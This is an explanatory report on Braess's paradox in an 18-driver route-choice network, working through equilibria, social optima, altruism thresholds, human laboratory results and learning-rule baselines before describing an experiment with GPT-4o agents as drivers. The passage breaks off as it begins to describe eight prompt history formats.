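# Language-model agents choosing routes in Braess-paradox networks

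## How a shortcut can slow every driver

Braess's paradox is the mathematical result that adding a road to a network can lengthen every driver's journey, even when the number of drivers stays the same and each picks the quickest route available. Closing a road can therefore sometimes speed everyone up. Dietrich Braess, a German mathematician, published the result in 1968. *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005) is an English translation of his paper.

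The paradox also occurs outside road networks. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, list mechanical and electrical systems, crowds of pedestrians and power grids among the systems where others have found it. It is harder to say how often it occurs on real streets. Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, call the field evidence mostly anecdotal, such as road improvements in the centre of Stuttgart that failed to bring the expected benefits and a newspaper article about the closing of 42nd Street in New York. They also cite an analysis of 246 links of the Boston road network which concluded that the paradox was more than a curiosity. How often the paradox occurs on real streets matters less for a route-choice experiment than for a city planner, because the experimenter sets the travel costs and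 the number of drivers, and so knows beforehand what a selfish driver would do.

### Braess's own example

In Braess's example, six cars travel from one point to another, and at first they have two routes. Each route has one road that takes 10 units of time per car on it and one that takes 50 units plus 1 per car. The cars split three and three, and each journey takes 30 + 53 = 83 units.

A planner now adds a road joining the midpoints of the two routes, with a travel time of 10 plus 1 for every car on it. Drivers can take the first congestible road, cross over, and finish on the other. At the existing traffic levels, with three cars on each old route and none on the new road, this path would take 30 + 10 + 30 = 70, compared with 83 on the old routes. Some drivers switch, and the traffic settles with two cars on each of the three routes. Each congestible road then carries four cars, and every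 route takes 92. All six drivers are 9 units worse off than before the road opened, and none of them can shorten their trip by changing route alone.

That last condition defines an equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no single driver can gain by changing route alone. Braess called this traffic pattern "critical" and contrasted it with the "optimal" one, now called the social optimum. Here, the social optimum means the assignment of drivers to routes with the lowest total travel cost. Braess himself judged a pattern by the time of its slowest driver, as do Bittihn and Schadschneider, who note that other researchers use the average or the sum. According to *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, a short page on the website of Braess's university, there is no real paradox, only a counterintuitive situation that comes from the difference between an equilibrium and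 an optimum.

The harm from the new road depends on how much traffic there is. With two cars in Braess's network, both take the new road, their journey takes 52, and no other arrangement would be quicker. With twenty cars, nobody takes it, because the congestible roads are so slow that using two of them no longer saves time, and every driver's journey on the old routes takes 160. The new road makes things worse only somewhere between these volumes. A "Braess network" is one in which adding a link raises every driver's travel time once all drivers choose selfishly, so whether a given map qualifies depends on the number of drivers as well as on the roads.

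### The 18-driver network

Most of what follows concerns slightly different costs. The economists Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009) used them in a laboratory experiment with human players, reported in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) later gave the same network to language models in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*.

Eighteen drivers travel from an origin O to a destination D. They can pass through a point L or through a point R. The segments O-L and R-D are congestible, and each costs a driver 10 points for every driver on it, that driver included. The segments L-D and O-R cost a fixed 210 points however many drivers use them. Without any link between L and R, there are two routes:

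- O-L-D, which costs 10 points per driver on O-L, plus 210.
- O-R-D, which costs 210, plus 10 points per driver on R-D.

The two routes are symmetric, and in equilibrium nine drivers take each. Each driver's travel time is 90 + 210 = 300. A driver who switched would be the tenth on the other route and would take 310, so nobody has a reason to move. If the split were ten and eight, a driver on the more crowded route could cut their travel time from 310 to 300 by switching, which would restore the even split.

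Then the experimenter opens a free link from L to R. This report calls the link the shortcut, O-L-R-D the shortcut route, and O-L-D and O-R-D the outer routes. Suppose the drivers are still split nine and nine between the outer routes, and one driver on O-L-D switches to the shortcut route. That driver still shares O-L with eight others, at a cost of 90, and becomes the tenth driver on R-D, at a cost of 100. The driver's total cost falls from 300 to 190, but the cost for each of the nine drivers who stayed on O-R-D rises to 310.

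Other drivers have the same reason to take the shortcut. The table shows each driver's travel time as more of them take it, with the remaining drivers split evenly between the outer routes.

| Drivers on the shortcut | Cost on the shortcut route | Cost on an outer route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 300 |
| 4 | 220 | 320 |
| 8 | 260 | 340 |
| 12 | 300 | 360 |
| 16 | 340 | 380 |
| 18 | 360 | – |

Drivers who stay on the outer routes are worse off as soon as others take the shortcut. Those on the shortcut lose fewer than the old 300 points until there are twelve of them, when they lose 300 again. Beyond twelve, every driver is worse off than before the link opened, but the shortcut is still the best route. When all 18 take it, each loses 180 points on O-L and 180 on R-D, 360 in total. A driver who switched back to an outer route alone would lose 180 + 210 = 390. All 18 taking the shortcut is the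 only equilibrium, and each driver loses 60 points more than in the equilibrium without the link.

### Why the shortcut is always cheaper

In Braess's own example, a driver's best route depends on what the others do. If all six cars took the new road, each would have a travel time of 60 + 16 + 60 = 136, but a driver who switched back to an old route would have a travel time of only 111. Each driver therefore has to guess what the others will do. Drivers in the 18-driver network don't have to guess, as a segment-by-segment comparison of the routes shows.

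A driver choosing between O-L-D and the shortcut route starts on O-L either way, so the costs differ only on the rest of the trip. On O-L-D, the rest is L-D, which costs a fixed 210 points. On the shortcut route, it is R-D, which costs each driver 10 points for every driver using it. The game has only 18 drivers, so R-D never costs more than 180 points, and the shortcut saves at least 30.

The shortcut also saves at least 30 compared with O-R-D. Both routes end on R-D, which adds the same amount to each, but O-R adds 210 while O-L adds at most 180.

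The exact saving is easy to write down. Let *m* be the number of the other 17 drivers who travel on R-D, by whatever route they reach it. Compared with O-L-D, the shortcut saves

210 − 10(*m* + 1) = 200 − 10*m*.

This is 200 points if no other driver uses R-D and falls to a minimum of 30 if all 17 others do. The formula is the same for a driver comparing the shortcut with O-R-D, except that *m* counts the other drivers on O-L.

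A route is a dominant choice if it is best for a driver whatever the others do. Dominance is strict if the route is always better than the alternatives, and weak if it is never worse and sometimes better. Goodyear and colleagues call the shortcut route a "weak dominant strategy", but the 30-point minimum shows that it is strictly dominant with their numbers.

The weaker term does fit a common textbook version of the paradox. Roughgarden's *Twenty Lectures on Algorithmic Game Theory* uses two wide roads that always take an hour and two narrow roads whose travel time in hours equals the fraction of traffic on them. Adding an instantaneous link between the narrow roads raises every driver's travel time from an hour and a half to two hours. But once all the traffic is on the new route, a narrow road takes an hour, the same as a wide one, so a single driver who left would lose no time. The 18-driver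 network would have the same tie if its fixed segments cost 180.

This distinction matters when interpreting a driver's choice. In Roughgarden's version, a driver who expects everyone else to take the new route has no selfish reason to prefer it, so a driver who stays off it may be indifferent. In the 18-driver network, avoidance (choosing an outer route when the shortcut is available) always earns the driver at least 30 fewer points than the shortcut would, whatever the driver expects the others to do.

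Repeating the game does not give selfish drivers a reason to avoid the shortcut. Gisches and Rapoport point out that in some repeated games, players can sustain an outcome better than the one-round equilibrium by threatening to punish anyone who deviates. The punishment must be worse than the equilibrium itself, which is impossible here. The most that 17 drivers can do to an eighteenth who responds sensibly is to crowd both congestible segments, which leaves the eighteenth with a cost of 360 on the shortcut route, the same as in equilibrium. The drivers also know that the experiment lasts 40 rounds. In the last round, the shortcut is dominant and there are no later rounds to consider, so selfish drivers take it. Since their choices in the round before cannot change that, they take the shortcut then too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. As Goodyear and colleagues state,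 the only equilibrium of the repeated game that survives this reasoning has all 18 drivers on the shortcut in every round.

Human players came close to following the theory. Rapoport and colleagues found that paid participants converged on the equilibrium routes even though their earnings fell sharply.

### The likeness to a prisoner's dilemma

The road problem resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects separately decide whether to stay silent or betray the other. Betrayal is the better choice for each suspect whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. *Braess's Paradox* (2026), an online explainer from Third Bit, presents the road problem as the same logic extended to any number of drivers, and Goodyear and colleagues also draw the comparison.

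In the 18-driver network, taking the shortcut is the equivalent of betrayal. The harm to others is largest relative to the driver's own gain when the last driver switches. With 17 drivers already on the shortcut, the eighteenth loses 30 fewer points by joining them but makes each of the others lose 10 more, 170 in all. Every driver faces a trade of this kind, and if all of them accept it, each loses 360 points.

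The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma has limits that affect how to interpret an experiment. Two suspects cooperate fully by keeping silent, but drivers who avoid the shortcut must also spread themselves over the two outer routes. If all 18 drivers chose O-L-D, each would incur 180 + 210 = 390 points, which is worse than the selfish equilibrium. Some use of the shortcut also lowers the total. Starting from an even split, the first driver to take it saves 110 points and adds only 90 points between the nine drivers on O-R-D. The social optimum therefore keeps a few drivers on the shortcut and averages slightly below 300 points per driver. Whether a driver's choice of route helps or harms the group depends on which routes the others take.

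Gisches and Rapoport also distinguish the Braess paradox from the prisoner's dilemma by what is surprising in each. They argue that a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is inefficient but not paradoxical, because there is no reason to expect selfish choices to serve the common good. The puzzle appears only when the game is repeated, because two players who reason backward from a known last round conclude that they should betray each other every time. In the road network, the surprise is that adding a shortcut makes all the drivers worse off, even though their aims are unchanged and they have one more option than before.

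### Putting a language model in the driver's seat

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce further text in reply to a request, or prompt. The term "agent" is loose here, because each driver's choice of route is a single call to the model. Goodyear and colleagues used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and called it once per round for each of the eighteen drivers. Every driver is the same model, but a setting called temperature, which the team set to 1, lets its answers vary between calls.

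The model keeps no memory between calls, so each prompt must contain everything a driver is to know about the game: the rules, the cost of every segment, a worked example and some record of the earlier rounds. The team adapted the rules from the instructions that the human players had read. The prompt ends by asking the model to think step by step and then name a route. The record of a driver's own past is what distinguishes it from the other drivers. The experimenters' program writes this record into the prompt, and the way they choose to write it is called the history format.

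The prompt also tells each driver to maximise its payoff, which is the 400 points it receives at the start of a round minus its travel cost. When all 18 drivers take the shortcut, each keeps 40 points, compared with 100 if they split evenly over the outer routes. A driver that follows the instruction and calculates correctly still takes the shortcut, whether it is the first round or the fortieth.

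Do language-model agents avoid the shortcut when it is open to them? Does their choice change over repeated rounds, and if so, do they learn to take the shortcut or avoid it? If some agents stay on the outer routes, is the reason concern for the other drivers, a mistake about travel times, or training data that describes Braess's paradox?

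## Setting the costs so that avoidance can be read

If six of the 18 drivers take the shortcut in a typical round, the other 12 have each given up points, since the shortcut is the dominant choice. The count doesn't show why they did so, because 18 drivers choosing at random would produce the same number, and so would 18 drivers who all care a good deal about one another. An experimenter therefore needs to work out before the first round what selfish, altruistic and random drivers would each do at the chosen costs. Figures below without a named source are this report's own calculations from the costs that Goodyear and colleagues used.

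### What is best for the group

Let *X* be the number of drivers on O-L and *Y* the number on R-D. Those on O-L pay 10*X* each, or 10*X*² between them, and those on R-D pay 10*Y*². A driver who stays off either of these roads pays 210 for a fixed segment instead. The total cost is therefore

10*X*² + 10*Y*² + 210(36 − *X* − *Y*).

The two congestible roads can be treated separately. Raising the number of drivers on one of them from nine to ten adds 190 points of congestion and saves a fixed 210, so the group gains 20. An eleventh driver adds and saves 210, leaving the total unchanged. A twelfth adds 230 and saves 210, so the group loses 20. The total is therefore lowest when each road carries ten or eleven drivers. Drivers on the shortcut route use both roads, so *X* + *Y* is 18 plus the number on the shortcut. This means the social optimum has two, three or four drivers on the shortcut,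 with a total of 5,360 points, or about 297.8 per driver.

If all drivers avoid the shortcut and split evenly between the two outer routes, the total cost is 5,400 points, or 300 per driver, which is very slightly worse than the optimum. The total is also 5,400 when six drivers take the shortcut and six take each outer route.

The optimum is also unequal. Four drivers take the shortcut at a cost of 220 each, while the other fourteen each have a cost of 320. Agents that cannot communicate have no obvious way to decide which four take the shortcut. An experimenter should not treat zero drivers on the shortcut as perfect altruism, or three as remaining selfishness.

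The price of anarchy is the usual measure of how much selfish choice raises a group's total cost. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) defines it as the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. For the 18-driver network it is 6,480 / 5,360, or about 1.21. Dividing 360 by 300 gives a similar figure, 1.2, but that ratio measures the harm done by opening the link.

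*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) gives 4/3 as the upper limit on the price of anarchy when costs are linear, and the textbook Braess network reaches it. That limit applies when there are so many drivers that no single one noticeably affects congestion. With a finite number of drivers the worst case is higher, and a formula that Chen and colleagues cite puts it at 2.5.

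An experimenter can also apply the ratio to behaviour that is not in equilibrium. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) divides the expected cost of the drivers' current behaviour by the optimal cost and calls the result the "price of learning". On this scale, the selfish equilibrium scores 1.21 and evenly split avoidance about 1.01.

### How much a driver has to care

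Chen and colleagues model an altruistic driver as minimising (1 − α) times its own cost plus α times the total cost of all drivers. The total includes the driver's own cost, so this is the same as minimising its own cost plus α times everyone else's. α is thus the altruism weight, which is 0 for a selfish driver and 1 for an impartial one. Other papers use a different scale. Chen and colleagues describe one that weights the driver's own cost by 1 − ξ and the others' costs by ξ. An impartial driver then has a ξ of 0.5, so a reported weight of 0.5 can't be interpreted without knowing which formula was used.

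Consider a driver choosing between O-L-D and the shortcut route when *m* of the other drivers are on R-D. Taking the shortcut saves the driver 200 − 10*m* points. It also puts one more car on R-D, which costs each of the *m* drivers there 10 points, or 10*m* in all. The driver stays off the shortcut if the harm to others, multiplied by the altruism weight, is greater than the saving:

α × 10*m* > 200 − 10*m*, or α > (20 − *m*) / *m*.

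If all 17 others are on R-D, the threshold is 3/17, or about 0.18, so even a little concern for them keeps the driver off the shortcut. With 14 others on R-D the threshold is 0.43, and with ten it reaches 1, because the saving and the harm are both 100. With nine, the saving exceeds the harm, so even an impartial driver would take the shortcut. The same formula applies to a driver considering O-R-D, with *m* counting the others on O-L.

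The same choice can therefore have different explanations, depending on how many others the driver expects to take the shortcut, since all the drivers choose at once. A driver who avoids the shortcut while expecting everyone else to take it may care only slightly about the others. A driver who avoids it while expecting an even split on the outer routes is making the group worse off, and altruism cannot explain that choice unless the driver values others above itself. To estimate an altruism weight, an experimenter has to find out what the driver expects or control it, for instance by telling the driver which routes the other 17 will take.

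When every driver has the same weight, the threshold also gives the number of drivers on the shortcut in equilibrium, where no driver can reduce its own weighted cost by switching routes.

| Altruism weight of every driver | Drivers on the shortcut | Average travel cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 360 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 344.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 311.1 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 300 |
| 1 | 2 to 4 | 297.8 |

If drivers count each point of other people's cost as half a point of their own, ten of the 18 still take the shortcut. If they give other people's cost any weight below 0.18, all 18 take it, so an experimenter using this network cannot distinguish weak altruism from none.

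An impartial driver behaves like a selfish one who pays a toll equal to the harm it causes, here 10 points for every other driver on a congestible road. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020) describes such tolls as a way to induce "artificial altruism" and notes that they lead to the optimum on any network if all drivers trade off time and money at the same rate. If there are few avoiders in an experiment without tolls, the drivers may therefore be able to find the optimum but have no reason to aim for it.

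### Why average cost cannot identify cooperation

A low average travel cost doesn't by itself show that drivers are cooperating, because random choice produces an average nearly as low as deliberate avoidance does. If each driver picks one of the three routes with equal probability, an average of six take each route, including the shortcut. The average cost would be 300 if exactly six took each route every round. But the numbers vary from round to round, and because congestion costs rise with the square of the traffic, this variation raises the average to about 304.4.

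If 18 drivers all avoid the shortcut but cannot agree on who goes where, and each tosses a coin between the outer routes, their average cost is 305, slightly higher than that of the random choosers. It falls to 300 only if they split exactly nine and nine. Gisches and Rapoport found a similar penalty for lack of coordination in the four-route network they used before adding links. Each driver's cost is 190 in a coordinated equilibrium, but averages 203.33 in the equilibrium where drivers randomise.

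Regret separates these two groups better. Goodyear and colleagues measure it as the best payoff a driver could have had in a round, with the others' choices held fixed, minus the payoff it got. Anyone who takes the shortcut therefore has zero regret. The coin-tossing avoiders average 115 points of regret a round, and the random choosers about 58. An altruist should have high regret because it knowingly gives up points, but a driver who misreads the costs has high regret too.

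Mistakes can also lower the group's cost. If all 18 drivers are on the shortcut and one moves to an outer route by accident, the total falls by 140 points, the same as if the driver had moved out of kindness.

Gisches and Rapoport's human experiment shows how payoffs alone can mislead. Participants chose among six routes in a larger Braess network. In one condition they saw everyone's choices and payoffs after each round, and in the other they learned only about their own route. The less informed groups earned 11.3% more, but they also moved towards the equilibrium routes more slowly, and in a Braess network slower learning alone can raise earnings. An observer who had only the payoffs might have concluded that these groups cooperated more.

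Raising every driver's altruism weight lowers the average cost in the 18-driver network, as the table above shows, but this is not true of road networks in general. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, show that altruists reduce congestion in traffic that mixes altruistic and selfish drivers, but their guarantee requires that every driver can use every route and that no part of the network behaves like a Braess network. Chen and colleagues report that the worst-case price of anarchy in linear congestion games rises with altruism, from 2.5 when all drivers are selfish to 3 when all are impartial. These bounds apply to a whole class of games and do not predict what will happen on a given map, so an experimenter who moves to a new network has to work out the effect of altruism again.

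### How the fixed cost changes the meaning of avoidance

Changing the 210-point cost of the fixed segments changes what a selfish driver does, even if the map and the other costs stay the same. The table gives the results for four values of this cost. The second column shows how much the shortcut saves a driver when everyone else is using it, which is when the saving is smallest.

| Cost of each fixed segment | Smallest saving from the shortcut | On the shortcut in equilibrium | On the shortcut at the optimum | Price of anarchy |
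|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −30 | 10 to 12 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 180 | 0 | 16 to 18 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 190 | 10 | 18 | 0 to 2 | 1.29 |
| 210 | 30 | 18 | 2 to 4 | 1.21 |

At 150 points, the network is still a Braess network, because adding the link raises each driver's cost from 240 to between 280 and 300. But a driver gains nothing from the shortcut once 14 others are on the road it leads to, so six to eight drivers stay on the outer routes in equilibrium. If seven agents avoided the shortcut at these costs, they would be doing what selfish drivers do. At 210 points, the same seven would each have given up at least 30 points by avoiding it.

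At 180, the costs match the textbook version, in which an agent loses nothing by being the only one to avoid the shortcut. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) used that version in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*. They found that groups of simple learning programs could do better on average than the equilibrium, although each program learned only from its own travel times.

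Values between 180 and 190 give a simpler cooperative benchmark than 210. At 185, for example, the shortcut is always strictly better for the driver, and total avoidance with an even split is the only social optimum, at 275 points per driver. But a driver surrounded by shortcut users saves only 5 points by joining them, and an agent might overlook or disregard so small a difference. At 210, drivers who avoid the shortcut lose a substantial number of points, but total avoidance is no longer the social optimum. For testing whether agents will give up something for the group, 210 still seems the better choice, as long as the experimenter does not treat total avoidance as the optimum.

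### What to fix and report

The number of drivers matters as much as the costs. If the congestible segments cost 10 points per driver using them and the fixed segments cost 210, the shortcut is both strictly dominant and harmful only for groups of 15 to 20. Ten drivers would all take it, at a cost of 200 each instead of 260, so avoiding it would hurt both the driver and the group. With 40 drivers, at most two would use it in equilibrium, so even selfish drivers would nearly all avoid it. *The negation of the Braess paradox as demand increases* (2010) is about this disappearance of the paradox in heavy traffic. An experimenter who adds agents to make a simulation more realistic can therefore change what it tests, even if the network stays the same.

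Reports should give costs as well as payoffs, because the starting endowment affects how large an effect looks. In the 18-driver network, opening the link raises the equilibrium cost by 20%, but with the endowment of 400 points, the payoff falls by 60%. With an endowment of 1,000, it would fall by less than 9%. Gisches and Rapoport chose their endowment so that removing the added links would double the equilibrium payoff, although the travel cost fell by only 21%. If a language model's prompt gives only payoffs, the endowment also changes how large the effect appears in the prompt.

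The benchmarks belong in the report beside the results. In the 18-driver network, selfish drivers all take the shortcut, at an average cost of 360. The social optimum has two to four drivers on the shortcut at 297.8, random choice has six at 304.4, and avoiders who toss coins have none at 305. A group average near one of these figures is only a starting point, because different kinds of drivers can produce the same average. An average of six on the shortcut could come from the same six drivers taking it every round while the other twelve avoid it, or from all 18 each taking it about a third of the time.

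Records for each driver can separate such cases. In the last ten rounds of the fully informed condition in Gisches and Rapoport's experiment, about two people in each group of 18 avoided the new routes on average. Of the 90 participants, 43 never avoided them and another 17 did so only once or twice, so a minority accounted for most of the avoidance. Gisches and Rapoport suggested that these people may have been signalling to the others to follow their example.

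Individual costs matter too, because a low average can hide higher costs for some drivers. Michailidis and colleagues compared average travel costs between groups of simulated commuters and found that those who learned faster gained more from a new link. In the 18-driver network, an even split over all three routes gives an average cost of 300 points, the same as when drivers coordinate perfectly to avoid the shortcut, but the cost is 240 for each driver on the shortcut and 330 for everyone else.

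## What people and simple learning programs do in the same network

The benchmarks calculated so far describe drivers who behave the same way in every round. People need time to find their best route, and many stay on the outer routes while they learn. Judging a language model's choices in the 18-driver network therefore requires knowing what paid volunteers did there. It is also useful to compare the model with a simple learning program that gives no weight to other drivers' outcomes.

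### Paid volunteers

Rapoport, Gisches and Mak (2022), in *Strategic Decisions in Directed Networks*, describe the 2009 experiment. The 108 college students played in six groups of 18, and their pay depended on their points. Three groups played 40 rounds without the link and then 40 rounds with it, while the other three played in the opposite order. The order made no difference to the routes they chose. Goodyear and colleagues cite this finding to explain why they ran the two networks as separate experiments with language models.

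With the link open, an average of 14.82 drivers took the shortcut, 1.72 took O-L-D and 1.47 took O-R-D. Each group therefore chose an outer route about 127 times over the 40 rounds, or more than one choice in six. *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game* (Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues, 2007) reports, from a 2005 working paper on the experiment, that every player in all six groups was on the shortcut by round 40, so few of the outer-route choices can have come at the end. Comparing a language model only with the human average misses the fact that people reached the equilibrium.

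According to Aoki and colleagues, the endowment in the working paper was 420 points. The language models' prompt gives 400, so travel costs are a safer basis than payoffs for comparing the models with people. Goodyear and colleagues give no standard error for the human average, which comes from only six groups, so a small gap between people and a language model may be due to chance.

In their book, Rapoport and colleagues argue that large groups behave more selfishly than pairs. In a group of 18, the harm from one driver's choice is spread over many people, choices are anonymous, and drivers can't reward or punish each other individually. This explanation fits the result, but so does mild concern for others, because any altruism weight below 0.18 still leads all 18 drivers to the shortcut. The researchers deliberately recorded only choices, not attitudes such as dislike of inequality, so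 we can't tell from their data why people stayed off the shortcut in the earlier rounds.

### Replications and exceptions

Aoki and colleagues repeated the experiment in Japan with 144 students in eight groups, using the same costs and an endowment of 400 points. Each group played 40 rounds without the link, 40 with it, and then 40 without it. The number of drivers on the shortcut again moved towards 18, although a few participants still chose outer routes at the end.

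Average payoffs with the link open ranged from 46.5 to 59.4 points across the four conditions, compared with 40 in equilibrium. If the remaining drivers split evenly between the outer routes, those payoffs correspond to roughly 15 to 17 drivers on the shortcut. The conditions differed in whether participants had paid towards the link or believed they had helped to choose it. Each condition had only two groups, so some of the spread may be variation between groups.

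Aoki and colleagues attribute the difference between conditions mostly to one participant, who consistently departed from the equilibrium and raised the median payoff in one condition to 65 in the later rounds. But a single driver who always avoids the shortcut can raise the others' payoff only from 40 to 50, so other participants in that condition must have avoided it too.

Before the link opened in the Japanese experiment, the experimenters asked the 144 participants which network they would prefer to play next, and 83 chose the one with the link. After 40 rounds with the link, only ten did. Most participants had evidently learned that they were better off without it, yet nearly all of them were taking the shortcut by then.

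An earlier experiment with students in Hong Kong used the same costs but varied the number of drivers. According to the book by Rapoport and colleagues, all 24 groups of ten quickly settled on the shortcut, which at that size benefits everyone. All 12 groups of 20 also settled on it, but more slowly, and lost heavily by doing so. In groups of 40, where selfish drivers have almost no use for the shortcut, about 90% of participants stayed off it. So participants' use of the shortcut depended on how much it saved them. The groups of ten also had more reason to settle quickly than the groups of 20, because when everyone else is on the shortcut, it saves a driver 110 points in a group of ten but only 10 in a group of 20.

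People follow the equilibrium less closely in more complicated networks. In the 2009 study's second experiment, two new links raised the number of routes from three to five. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each of the two new routes, so neither is dominant. After 80 rounds, only two-thirds of the participants were taking the new routes. Rapoport and colleagues suggest that the other third may have realised that the old routes were better for the group, or that 80 rounds were too few for everyone to learn, but the route choices alone are not enough to tell which.

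Gisches and Rapoport describe the support for the paradox as statistically significant but weaker in that second experiment and in a 2008 study by the same team, which used networks with unequal costs. In Gisches and Rapoport's own six-route network, the fully informed groups averaged 9.4 drivers on the two new routes in the first round and 15.6 in the sixtieth, still short of the 18 in equilibrium.

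To explain this slow approach, Gisches and Rapoport used a learning model in which each simulated driver keeps a score for every route. After each round, each route's score changes by the difference between its payoff and the driver's target payoff. For routes the driver did not take, the change is half that difference if participants could see those routes' payoffs, and zero if they could not. Drivers choose routes with higher scores more often.

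The model includes no concern for other players' payoffs, yet it reproduced the gradual move to the new routes and the failure to reach equilibrium in 60 rounds. Gisches and Rapoport fitted the model's settings to their data, so the close match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. It still shows that selfish learning alone can produce avoidance of the new routes that lasts for dozens of rounds.

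### Two learning rules on the 18-driver network

Goodyear and colleagues ran two standard learning rules on the same network as their language models, with 18 simulated drivers, 40 rounds and 50 trials of each rule. The first, multiplicative weights, uses the cost of every route, including those the driver did not take. The human players had similar information, since they learned after each round how many drivers had taken each route and could work out the costs from that.

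Under multiplicative weights, each driver gives every route a weight, starting at 1, and chooses a route with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the driver multiplies each route's weight by

e^(−0.75 × *c* / 400),

where *c* is what the route cost, or would have cost, the driver in that round. The 0.75 is the learning rate, which controls how strongly each round affects the next choice.

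All three weights start equal, so an average of six drivers take the shortcut at first. The shortcut is dominant, so its weight grows relative to the others in every round, but more slowly as the shortcut fills up. In the first round, the shortcut saves a driver about 87 points on average, and its weight relative to an outer route rises by about 18%. Once everyone else is on it, it saves only 30 points and its relative weight rises by about 6%.

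Goodyear and colleagues report that an average of 13.87 drivers took the shortcut under this rule. Working through the formula without chance variation gives almost the same average, 13.8, with the number rising from six drivers in round 1 to between 11 and 12 in round 10, about 15 in round 20 and about 17 in round 40. The calculated average depends heavily on the learning rate, falling to about 11 drivers at half the rate and rising to nearly 16 at double the rate. Because 13.87 is the result for only one setting of the rule, a language model with a lower average has not necessarily learned more slowly than selfish learners in general.

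The second rule, EXP3, uses only the cost of the route the driver took. A driver sees the costs of rarely chosen routes less often, so the rule divides each observed cost by the probability of choosing that route before updating the route's weight. It also makes a share of choices at random to explore. Goodyear and colleagues report that, with an exploration rate of 0.75, an average of 13.81 drivers took the shortcut, nearly the same as with multiplicative weights.

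The rate of 0.75 and the reported average don't fit the standard form of EXP3. At that rate, a driver would choose at random three-quarters of the time, which gives each of the three routes a probability of 0.25. Taking the shortcut the rest of the time would raise its probability to at most 0.5, or an average of nine drivers out of 18. The reported average must come from a different setting or a variant of the rule. An experimenter who wants a baseline for learning from one's own payoffs should run EXP3 again.

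### Reinforcement learners in other Braess networks

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. Several studies of Braess networks use Q-learning, in which each driver keeps an estimate of how good each route is. After every trip, the driver moves the estimate for the chosen route part of the way towards the latest result. The driver usually picks the route with the best estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to keep exploring.

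Q-learners, which are simple learning programs, did better than the equilibrium in the textbook Braess network, and Carissimo and colleagues describe the improvement as significant. Avoiding the shortcut carries a larger penalty in the 18-driver network, so the benefit there may differ in size.

A Q-learner can fail to find a dominant route because it compares results from different rounds, while dominance compares routes within the same round. Suppose a driver in the 18-driver network takes the shortcut when 16 drivers are on it and pays 340. In another round, when only four drivers are on the shortcut, the same driver takes an outer route and pays 320. Judging by these two results, the outer route looks better, although the shortcut was cheaper in both rounds. Multiplicative weights avoids this mistake because it compares all three routes in every round.

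Carissimo and colleagues chose Q-learning partly for this reason. They note that "no-regret" learners, such as multiplicative weights, stop making avoidable losses in the long run and end up in the equilibrium of this game. Policy-gradient methods change the probability of each choice directly in small steps. Carissimo and colleagues say that learners which update gradually like this tend to move towards an equilibrium, though it may not be stable. In their Q-learning simulations, a recommender system guided the drivers to the social optimum by choosing the signals they received, even though each driver was learning only to shorten its own trip.

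Other studies suggest that learners don't always beat the equilibrium. Michailidis and colleagues cite work on parallel roads, a simpler network than Braess's, in which Q-learners that explored very little ended up in the inefficient equilibrium. Bittihn and Schadschneider simulated individual cars moving with random fluctuations on a Braess network. Some drivers chose routes based on memories of their own trips, and others used information like that in a navigation app. Both kinds of information led to the equilibrium in which the new road slows everyone down.

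### How slow or noisy learning resembles altruism

Selfish learners can take the shortcut about as often, on average, as altruists. If every driver in the 18-driver network had an altruism weight of 0.3, 14 would take the shortcut in equilibrium. Drivers that learn by multiplicative weights have an altruism weight of 0, yet almost exactly 14 of them take it on average. The human average of 14.82 is also close.

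Counting the drivers on the shortcut in each round can separate these two cases. The count stays at 14 for a group of altruists in equilibrium, while for drivers using multiplicative weights it passes 14 in about round 17 and keeps rising towards 18. But a steady count would not prove altruism, because random choices can also keep drivers off the shortcut. Suppose all 18 drivers have learned that the shortcut is best, but each still picks one of the three routes at random in 30% of rounds. On average, 14.4 of them would then take the shortcut, however long the experiment ran.

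## The 18-driver experiment with GPT-4o agents

People who played the 18-driver network ended up taking the shortcut, and selfish learning programs moved towards it. When Goodyear and colleagues put GPT-4o agents into the same network, the average number taking the shortcut ranged from 4.74 to 17.71 of the 18, depending on how the experimenters' program presented the earlier rounds in the prompt. The model, the costs and the rules of the game stayed the same throughout.

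### How the experiment ran

All 18 agents ran on gpt-4o-2024-08-06. In each of the 40 rounds, a program collected the agents' routes, worked out each agent's payoff and regret, and used them to build the prompts for the next round.

The agents read nearly the same rules as the human players, and their prompt included an instruction to maximise their payoff. Language models can favour an option because of its label, so Goodyear and colleagues renamed the two middle points from A and B, used in the human study, to L and R to try to reduce that bias.

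Unlike the human groups, each group of agents played only one network, with or without the shortcut, which saved money on calls to the model. The agents who had the shortcut had therefore never played without it.

Goodyear and colleagues ran each learning program 50 times, but their description of the language-model set-up gives only the number of agents and rounds, not the number of trials. They must have run at least three trials in one format, because they report a result for a measure that they could not compute for two of that format's trials. Each trial takes 720 calls to the model, so a small number of trials would not be surprising. The number matters because agents in the same trial respond to one another's choices, so the 720 choices are far from independent observations. For this reason, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) count each run as one observation in *Warned alike, AI agents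 avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, a study of a simpler two-road game.

### Eight ways to write the history

The history format combines three choices, each with two options, which makes eight formats.

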